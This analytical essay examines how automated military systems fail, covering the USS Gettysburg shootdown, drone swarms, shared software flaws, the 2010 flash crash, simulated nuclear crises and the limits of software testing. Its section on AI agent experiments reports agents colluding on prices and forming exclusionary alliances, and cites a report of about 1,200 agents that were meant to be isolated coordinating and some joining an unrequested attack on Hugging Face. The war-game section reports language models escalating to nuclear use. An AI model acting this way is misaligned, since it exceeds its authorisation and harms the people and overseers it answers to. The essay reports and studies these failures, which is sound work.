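Eyer wrote more than nine months before the Navy released its report, and he relied on unnamed sources. Navy officials later confirmed part of his account, telling reporters that Aegis had software faults and that its problem with IFF was not limited to cruisers. They said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on corrections. They did not mention the three kinds of stuck message.

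It is also unclear whether CEC was working when the ship fired. Eyer says that it was down that night, and that the crew knew and had failed to report it. The investigation, as TWZ quotes it, records "IFF not correlating with CEC" as a recurring fault. Both could be true, since CEC must have been running when sailors saw that fault but could still have been off at 23:25. The investigators' list of deficient systems does not settle the question, because TWZ's version includes "CDEC", possibly a misprint for CEC, without saying what was wrong with it.

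The recorded fault casts doubt on Eyer's claim that a working CEC would have removed any chance of the shootdown. If the ship could not match IFF replies to CEC's tracks, the crew might have tracked the jet accurately without knowing whose it was.

### Training or technology

The Navy's public explanation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up firmly when a decision looks wrong) on the cruiser. It mentions no technical fault. An article in The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists the malfunctions in the IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

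Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy replaced Hodges about a month after the shootdown.

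This explanation accounts for much that the software does not. Sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, but the watch on duty when the ship fired had not been told. A crew that knew the return plan would also have expected friendly jets near the carrier. But training could not have made the computer deliver a position report. Investigators judged the captain against "the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. He was wrong by that standard, but much of the information he needed seems not to have reached him from other people or the ship's systems.

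The software alone does not explain the Gettysburg's case either. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and a Navy officer said that the IFF fault existed "across the board". Yet the Business Insider article describes the Gettysburg's case as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. The only other one it mentions was in February 2024, when a German warship mistakenly targeted an American drone, but its missiles never arrived because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Something else must have set the Gettysburg apart, and the lack of joint training, the confusion about the plan and the change of watch are obvious candidates. The comparison is rough, though, because the fault may have been worse on the Gettysburg than on other ships.

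When Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" from the group's proficiency and the state of its equipment. The Navy knew about many of the weaknesses separately. A reliable IFF and a crew that knows the flight plan can each partly compensate for the lack of the other, but the Gettysburg had neither on 22 December.

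The cruiser's captain decided to fire that night, so a human was in the loop. His approval gave little protection because he depended on the same displays and reports that had misled his crew. Some of the people with better information were elsewhere in the strike group. According to Eyer, a woman announced on the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it or say it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

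## Swarms and fleets that share the same software

The USS Gettysburg and the jets it fired at ran different software. If a military launches a hundred identical drones, they all run the same program, which creates two further ways to fail. The drones react to one another, so the group can fall into a pattern that no drone would show alone. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. The drones also share the same software mistakes, so one flaw can affect all of them at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

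Testing a single drone may reveal a flaw that all the drones share, but it cannot reveal a pattern that emerges only when drones react to one another.

### From local rules to a flock

Swarm designers took the idea from starlings and fish. A flock's movement comes from a few simple rules that every member follows. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* explains that no central brain directs the flock. Under a typical set of rules for drones, each one keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, stays near the middle of the group and matches its neighbours' heading.

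The heading rule alone shows how easily the pattern can change. Suppose two drones' headings differ by 40 degrees, and once a second each drone turns towards the other's heading by a fraction *k* of the gap. Since both turn, the new gap is (1 − 2*k*) times the old one. If each drone's camera takes a second to process an image, the drone corrects the gap as it was one second earlier, so the new gap is the present gap minus 2*k* times the previous one. The table gives the gap in degrees, and a negative number means the drones have turned past each other.

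| Seconds | *k* = 0.4, no delay | *k* = 0.6, no delay | *k* = 0.4, delay | *k* = 0.6, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −24 | −56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −46 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −11 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 76 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −102 |

Without the delay, the drones line up within three seconds at either setting. With it, drones set at *k* = 0.4 wobble and then settle, while those set at 0.6 swing wider and wider. An engineer who raised *k* from 0.4 to 0.6 on drones with fast cameras would notice no harm, and one who fitted slower cameras to drones set at 0.4 would see only the temporary wobble. Each change would therefore pass its own test, but making both breaks up the formation.

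A lost signal can also change the pattern, as it might in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. According to The Straits Times, the colour of each drone's wings marks its place in a queue for targets. If a drone sees the one ahead miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that merely loses sight of the one ahead may also move up the queue, and the drones behind it may then do the same. Suppose five drones are attacking five targets, and each takes the target after the one chosen by the drone in front. Smoke hides the second drone from the third, which can still see the first and so takes the second target. The fourth then takes the third target, and the fifth takes the fourth. Two drones attack the second target and none attacks the fifth, although every drone has followed the rule.

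### How much of a swarm is automatic

The word "swarm" does not reliably describe the drones in use. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), people routinely misapply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Drones that fly separately to programmed coordinates can share a flaw, but they cannot produce emergent behaviour if they never react to each other.

In most of the systems that do coordinate, the software controls movement and divides up the targets, while a person decides what to attack. The simplest form of this coordination is more than 20 years old. When a British aircraft fires a salvo of Brimstone anti-tank missiles, the first attacks the most important target and the second attacks the next most important. The table draws on The Straits Times, a manufacturer's account in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, and a government account in the Ministry of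 Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

| System | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika | Flies the drones to an area and keeps them circling | Identifies targets and orders the strike |
| Swarmer | Sends several drones to an area, and can carry out the strike | Selects the targets or flies the attack |
| Nemyx | Attacks in order of priority and replaces lost drones | Selects the target |
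| Ukrainian cargo drones | Plans routes and prevents collisions | Marks the area and flies the final minutes |

Drone swarms are still small. Swarmer's first reported success involved one scout drone and two bombers, and the company has tested groups of up to 25. Its American chief executive told AFP that the company had used early swarm technology in combat since April 2024, but the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre described drone swarms as still "in the testing phase". Both may be right, depending on how much coordination a group needs to count as a swarm. The Pentagon was at a similar stage in June 2026, when it chose 25 companies for a demonstration in Florida under its Swarm Forge programme (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*).

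The V2U may be an exception. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, partly because captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence had found a modem through which a person could fly the drone over a mobile network. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone.

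Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays a report that seven V2Us circled over a village before diving at cars and people in its market. That would be a coordinated attack, but the report does not establish whether the drones or a person chose the market. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the V2U "may have a swarm capability".

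Russia's defence ministry makes a larger claim for another drone, the Geran-2. An article in its magazine describes groups of 20 to 30 drones that divide scouting, decoy and strike roles among themselves, according to TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*. The claim comes from one side in a war and is hard to check.

If people choose the targets, a fault in the group's rules will mostly waste drones or leave a target undamaged. The same fault is far more dangerous when the drones also decide what counts as a target.

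### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Better evidence on group failures comes from experiments with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had such agents schedule meetings. In one task, a professor's agent had to find a half-hour slot to meet with one, three, five or seven teaching assistants, each represented by an agent that had access only to that assistant's calendar. The researchers say a single agent with all the calendars could solve the task. They ran each version ten times.

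When every agent used the model GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 50 per cent with one assistant to 20 per cent with seven. When the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, the rate fell from 70 per cent with one assistant to zero with three or more. None of the agents was trying to cheat. The professor's agent held a separate conversation with each assistant and, while replying to one, could not see what the others had told it. Some groups kept exchanging messages and never agreed on a time, while in others the assistants booked different times for the same meeting.

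Giving each agent one memory shared across all its conversations raised the success rate with seven assistants from zero to 90 per cent in the version with Opus. But in a second task, in which students' agents sought individual meetings with the professor, agents in some runs with shared memory made a new error, mistaking an existing appointment for the one they were arranging and altering it.

The researchers also put all the agents into a group chat that delivered messages to everyone in the same order. This greatly reduced the number of messages, but success with Opus tended to be lower than with shared memory alone, because agents wrote replies before reading the latest message. One would accept Tuesday while another was asking for Wednesday, and by the time the first had switched to Wednesday, the second had switched back to Tuesday. The delayed drones fail for the same reason, since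 each corrects a disagreement that has already changed.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents with competing interests, A, B and C, that each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job on the same processor. They needed 30 hours in all, but only the first 20 were cheap. After finishing a job, an agent could move another agent to the front of the queue. A did this after its first job in four of six trials, and never to help B. When moving an agent was free, A and C tended to help each other through both jobs, which used up the 20 cheap hours, and B could not afford the expensive ones. An $80 fee made the alliance temporary and reduced such failures.

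In another of their experiments, three agents sold identical goods over ten rounds. Competition should have pushed prices down towards cost. Instead, prices kept rising or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five with the same advice and a patient, profit-seeking persona. With so few runs, the differences between these versions may be chance, but the experiment still shows that agents can collude without being told to.

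The scheduling experiment is closer to a military swarm, whose members are meant to pursue one goal. Neither experiment used weapons, and a drone that follows fixed rules will not form an alliance. The failures in timing and memory are more likely to occur in a swarm, because drones also act on partial and outdated information.

Other researchers describe a similar problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents that each take what they currently need from a shared reserve can together exhaust it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in a network.

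Agents have also coordinated outside experiments designed to study coordination. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating and organising joint projects in July 2026. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

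*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes testing the assembled group over many rounds, in conditions close to those of its eventual use. This is harder than testing one agent because harmful patterns may take time to develop.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

A fleet can also fail without any interaction between its members. Suppose that a military sends out 1,000 weapons and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target during an operation. If the failures are independent, like sensors burning out at random, the probability that exactly *n* weapons fail is

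C(1000, *n*) × 0.001ⁿ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁿ,

where C(1000, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* weapons out of 1,000. Now suppose instead that the whole risk comes from one software flaw. In 999 operations out of 1,000 nothing triggers it, and in the remaining one it affects every copy.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
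| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is the same for both fleets, so they would count as equally safe under a requirement that sets only a maximum failure rate per weapon. The fleet with the shared flaw would even look better for a long time, because it has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 operations without a failure. Over the same number of operations, the other fleet would produce about 100 failures for engineers to study.

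Scharre asks militaries to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together if they began to fail. The damage would depend partly on the weapon. A single-use munition such as the Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, but a drone that fires missiles could keep attacking until it ran out. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

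Scharre's example of a shared flaw comes from the F-22 fighter. On the type's first deployment to the Pacific, eight aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. His source is a retired Air Force general's remarks on television, so the technical details are thin. The aircraft shared a trigger as well as a flaw, because they crossed the line together. The size of the Patriot's clock error in 1991, by contrast, depended on how long each battery had been running. Faults that depend on the date or a common signal are more likely to affect the whole fleet at once.

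A fleet of a thousand weapons is realistic. The Pentagon sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to its Middle East command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), though these may not all have run the same program. Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* reports an order for 4,000 drones of a single design. When weapons share software, one update can correct a flaw in every copy, but it can also introduce a new one into all of them.

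### Whether people make more varied mistakes

Scharre argues that human operators protect a force against mass failure because people "tend to be idiosyncratic". One person's mistake may kill many, but thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake, so human errors are close to independent.

Human operators probably also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, because armies train people to respond alike. Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had all learned to fire early and trust the system. On the Gettysburg, one team mistook two friendly jets for missiles within about a minute.

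Even a weak link between people's errors makes many simultaneous errors much more likely. Suppose that 1,000 operators usually err independently, at the rate used above, but that in one operation in 10,000 they meet a situation in which their training misleads half of them. The average number of errors per operation rises only from 1 to 1.05, but ten or more errors now occur about once in 10,000 operations instead of once in nine million. On these invented figures, people are still safer than identical software, which fails on this scale once in 1,000 operations. The exact comparison is unreliable because it depends on how often the training misleads people and how many it affects.

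The Patriot battalion also supports Scharre's argument. Despite their shared training, officers in Alpha Battery held their fire against a false missile, and officers in Echo Battery stopped trusting their display after the F/A-18 shootdown. Copies of a fixed program would have kept treating the same data the same way.

But Scharre's argument assumes many operators, and swarms allow a military to use fewer. If one person directs 25 drones, 1,000 drones need only 40 operators, and one operator who chooses the wrong target can send all 25 to the wrong place. The 40 operators' judgements also won't be independent if every screen shows the same false classification. Operators are most useful when they have information from outside the weapon's software, such as a call from an air controller who knows which friendly jets are still flying.

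## How opposing automated systems can drive each other

A military can test its own drones together before launching them, but it can't test them with an enemy's drones, because rivals keep their software secret. The two sides' programs start reacting to each other as soon as they meet. They form a feedback loop, in which each side's action becomes the other side's input, and the response becomes the first side's next input.

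Two automated programs that respond to each other can escalate even when each is stable alone. Suppose two countries patrol the same stretch of sea. Country A's program keeps 1.2 times as many drones in the air as it detects on the other side, and Country B's keeps 1.1 times as many. If B always flew ten drones, A would send up twelve and stop there, so testing A's program against a fixed opponent would reveal no problem. B's program would pass the same test. But when the two programs respond to each other, each full round multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. Starting from twelve, A would have nearly 200 drones in the air after ten rounds.

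In general, if the two multipliers are *a* and *b*, the numbers grow when *ab* is greater than one and shrink when it is less than one. If B's multiplier were 0.8, both sides would slowly withdraw, even though Country A's program had not changed. A's engineers therefore need to know B's multiplier as well as their own to tell whether their software will escalate.

### Two booksellers

Two booksellers ran almost exactly this loop on Amazon in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies for sale, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out how the sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting them. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set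 its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

One round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, a rise of nearly 27 per cent a day. Early in the week, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give

$3,536,675.57 × 1.268429⁸ ≈ $23,698,700,

which is within $50 of the highest price Eisen recorded, $23,698,655.93. That was on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. At the old rate, the prices would have needed only 51 days to climb back.

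Each rule made some business sense. Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. These motives are speculation, and press coverage such as The Register's (2011) relied on Eisen's account. But the prices fit his two rules so closely that there is little doubt about the mechanism.

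This loop did no damage. It took one step a day, the prices were public, and nobody had to buy the book. Somebody eventually noticed and corrected the prices, but on a stock exchange, programs can go through thousands of steps before anyone notices.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

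Prices had been falling all day on news of the Greek debt crisis, and many buyers had withdrawn. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used both human traders and programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

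High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were probably the first buyers. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they began selling too. They passed contracts quickly between them, which raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it set its pace by volume. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

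A simplified model shows how following volume could create a loop. Suppose each contract the fund's program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading across the market. The program's sales each minute are then 0.09 × *m* times its sales the minute before, so they grow if *m* is more than about 11. Nobody measured *m* on the day, but 27,000 trades for 200 contracts kept is a ratio of 135 to one. The program's designers may well have thought 9 per cent a cautious figure, but whether it was depended on how often other programs would resell the same contracts.

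The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic halt on the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

The problem had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to work out whether the data was wrong or some disaster had happened. Some firms stopped trading. With almost no buyers left, a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

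The Dow Jones index lost about five percentage points in the crash itself, so Scharre overstates the sudden part of the fall in writing that it lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Slides presented by the SEC and CFTC (2010) later that month show the index 3.91 per cent below the previous day's close at 2:40 and 9.16 per cent below it at the lowest point, between 2:45 and 2:47.

### Who caused it

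The official account, that one large sale set off a chain of programs, soon drew objections. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report in *The Flash Crash*, the market data company Nanex argued that the fund behind the sale never submitted orders that would execute immediately at the going price. Other researchers found that about half of its orders were of this kind. A separate analysis found that the market showed signs of trouble hours before the sale began.

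Kirilenko and colleagues also examined every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on ordinary days. Together with the slower market makers, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 even though their programs had not malfunctioned. This analysis is only partly independent of the official report, because the report drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it.

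In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre quotes a CFTC official who said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped bring on the crash. If so, a person helped cause the crash by deliberately exploiting how other people's programs would react. An enemy who can predict how a weapon's program will react may likewise be able to trigger a runaway loop on purpose, which is a different danger from stumbling into one because the program is unpredictable.

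In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" for the 2010 flash crash. Most accounts still give automated trading some role in worsening the fall, and the comparison with weapons depends only on that.

### From flash crash to flash war

A flash war is a hypothetical escalation between automated forces that happens too fast for people to stop. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the dangers that writers on military AI expect, along with the risk that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation.

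Suppose a drone follows any foreign warship that comes within 20 kilometres of the coast. The warship automatically jams the drone's radio, because a drone that close might be guiding a missile. A battery on the coast treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires a missile at the ship. The ship shoots down the missile and fires at the battery. Each rule is defensible on its own, but the officers who wrote them did not know the other side's rules, and both governments might hear of the drone only after the battery had been hit.

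Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, perhaps because a machine malfunctioned. In inadvertent escalation, as with the drone on the coast, a state does what it intended but does not know it has crossed the other side's red line.

The political scientist Paul Bracken described an older form of this problem in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). The United States and the Soviet Union each had sensors monitoring the other's forces and alert procedures tied to what they detected. If one side put its bombers on alert as a precaution, the other would detect it and might take precautions too, which would look threatening to the first. Bracken argued that the two countries' warning and alert systems had in effect become one tightly coupled system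 that nobody had designed as a whole.

Unlike a flash war, the nuclear loop had people carrying out many of its steps. Some of them could interrupt it, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he judged a computer's missile warning to be false. But people following standing orders can behave much like a program, so including them slows the loop without necessarily stopping it.

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. Scharre points out that war has no such arbiter, so each military has to build its own way to stop its automated systems.

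### Simulated crises

Researchers use war games to study escalation because they can't experiment with real crises. In a war game that RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm things down. A war game can show that this kind of escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen with real forces.

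More recently, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play each other in pairs as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation in writing, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's action until both had chosen.

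Payne also included accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that the change was an accident.

Counting self-play twice, each model appeared 14 times. Converted from Payne's percentages, the number of appearances in which each model reached a given level was:

| Model | Nuclear alerts or other signals | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
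|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never went further than returning to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. As with the booksellers, neither side regularly made reductions that might have offset the other's increases.

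Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule, which turned an already extreme action into the most extreme one, but some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices. If the main text is right, the accidents were disastrous because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far. A random step up from a diplomatic protest would have done much less harm than one from a nuclear campaign.

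The games also show that a forecast based on an opponent's past behaviour can fail badly. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale was 175, the level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In two of these games, Gemini cited its rival's record of not carrying out threats and predicted restraint just before a nuclear strike. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

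There were only twenty-one games, and each was a contest that ended with one side winning, which may have encouraged aggression. Models played only against models, so the results do not show whether people would have done better. An earlier study that Payne summarises compared models with human experts in a simulated American–Chinese crisis and found the models of 2024 more aggressive. Newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on a wider range of nuclear decisions, including arms control.

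Payne's games were slow, which is their biggest limitation as evidence for the flash-war argument. The models wrote some 780,000 words over 329 turns, or about 2,400 words a turn, while an air defence program writes nothing like this before it fires. The experiment is much more relevant to what might happen if leaders took advice from such models in a crisis than to fast weapons, where the danger is that there is no time to deliberate.

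### Reasons for doubt

There is no known flash war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that there is no known accidental war of any kind, and that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it presumably comes mostly from forces in which people approved the important steps. It provides little evidence about forces that respond automatically to each other, because few such forces have met.

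In 2003, an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery from its own side, a small example of two armed systems triggering each other. According to Scharre, the attack destroyed the battery's radar but killed nobody. The exchange ended there, but it might have continued if the battery had been set to return fire automatically.

Weapons are also slower than trades. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, longer than the E-Mini's steepest fall lasted. At that range, officers may have time to telephone someone between salvos. At five kilometres they would have 17 seconds, and jamming and cyberattacks arrive almost instantly. The objection is therefore much stronger for distant forces than for ships and drones already close together.

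Ammunition sets another limit. If a side began with one missile and made each salvo 27 per cent larger than the last, like the book prices, it would use up a stock of 100 in about 14 salvos. The firing would then stop, whereas a price can keep rising. But nobody can cancel a missile strike the way exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May, and the two governments would still have to decide how to respond to the deaths.

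The most promising objection is that commanders can set limits in advance. In the Amazon case, a maximum price in either seller's program would have stopped both prices from rising, even if that seller knew nothing about the other's rule. A military could likewise forbid its weapons to fire across a border, or cap the number of shots they can fire before a person must approve more. One side's cap cannot make the other stop shooting, but it prevents the exchange from escalating indefinitely.

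Trading firms had limits too, however. On 6 May, many of their systems paused at preset thresholds, as intended, and the pauses helped remove buyers the market needed. Limits are rules, and they interact with other rules. An air defence battery that stops firing after ten shots is safer in a false alarm, but it cannot stop an eleventh missile in a real attack, and an enemy who learns the limit could overwhelm the battery by sending more missiles than that.

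Whether governments accept such limits may depend on what they fear most. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026) likewise argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on this ability to strike back, although experience may make people less likely to trust the machines too much. Payne cites recent experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control, which would give a state seeking that credibility a reason to leave out the override.

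## Why the number of possible interactions defeats exhaustive testing

Even a test team with every program from both sides of a war could not try all the situations the programs might produce. It would also struggle to show that failures are rare, because that takes far more successful tests than most people expect.

### Counting the situations

Suppose a weapon has 20 components, such as a radar, an IFF system and a data link, and each can be in any of ten states. Two components have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states, and all 20 have 10²⁰. A computer running a million tests a second would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years, to test every joint state. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) uses the same numbers for a device with 20 inputs, and notes that most budgets allow only a few hundred tests.

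Many joint states are impossible or harmless. An aircraft cannot be both parked and supersonic, for example. Even if only one state in a thousand were worth testing, testing them would still take about 3,000 years. The count also leaves out timing and sequence. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran in 1991 depended on how long the computer had been running, and the command that led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003 was dangerous only because commanders had earlier put the launchers on standby.

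Since nobody can test everything, some errors remain in the finished software. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at these lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reportedly removed every known error from the Space Shuttle's 500,000 lines, but the process was so labour-intensive that Scharre considers it impossible for much larger programs.

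### Counting the successful trials

A military might accept a weapon that fails very rarely. Testers could then run a random sample of realistic encounters and count the failures. If the encounters are independent and the weapon attacks wrongly with probability *p* in each, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

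(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the failure rate were above about 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. After *n* clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The table shows how many trials this requires.

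| Rate to be shown | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day | Wrong attacks at that rate in a million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years | 1 |

A weapon that errs once in 10,000 encounters would seem dependable in a demonstration, because it has a 99 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a mistake. Over a million encounters, it would make about 100 wrong attacks. That many encounters is realistic, since Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in the 2003 war.

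All the trials must also test the same software. If the weapon fails and engineers correct the fault, they have a new program, and the correction may have introduced a worse fault. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the only way to gain confidence in a correction from test results is to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure. A simulator could run three million encounters quickly, but this would measure the failure rate only in simulation.

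### What very high reliability would take

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of reasoning to computer systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

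One shortcut Butler and Finelli examined is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target failure rate, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, some versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and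 Finelli calculate that if joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal none.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the tester's prior beliefs. For a tester who starts with no useful beliefs, the chance that a program will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

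*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000.

More testing also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time to the next failure less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and programmers fix them, so the faults that remain seldom cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Few testers would see such a fault, but in a fleet of 1,000 weapons running continuously it would appear about every five years.

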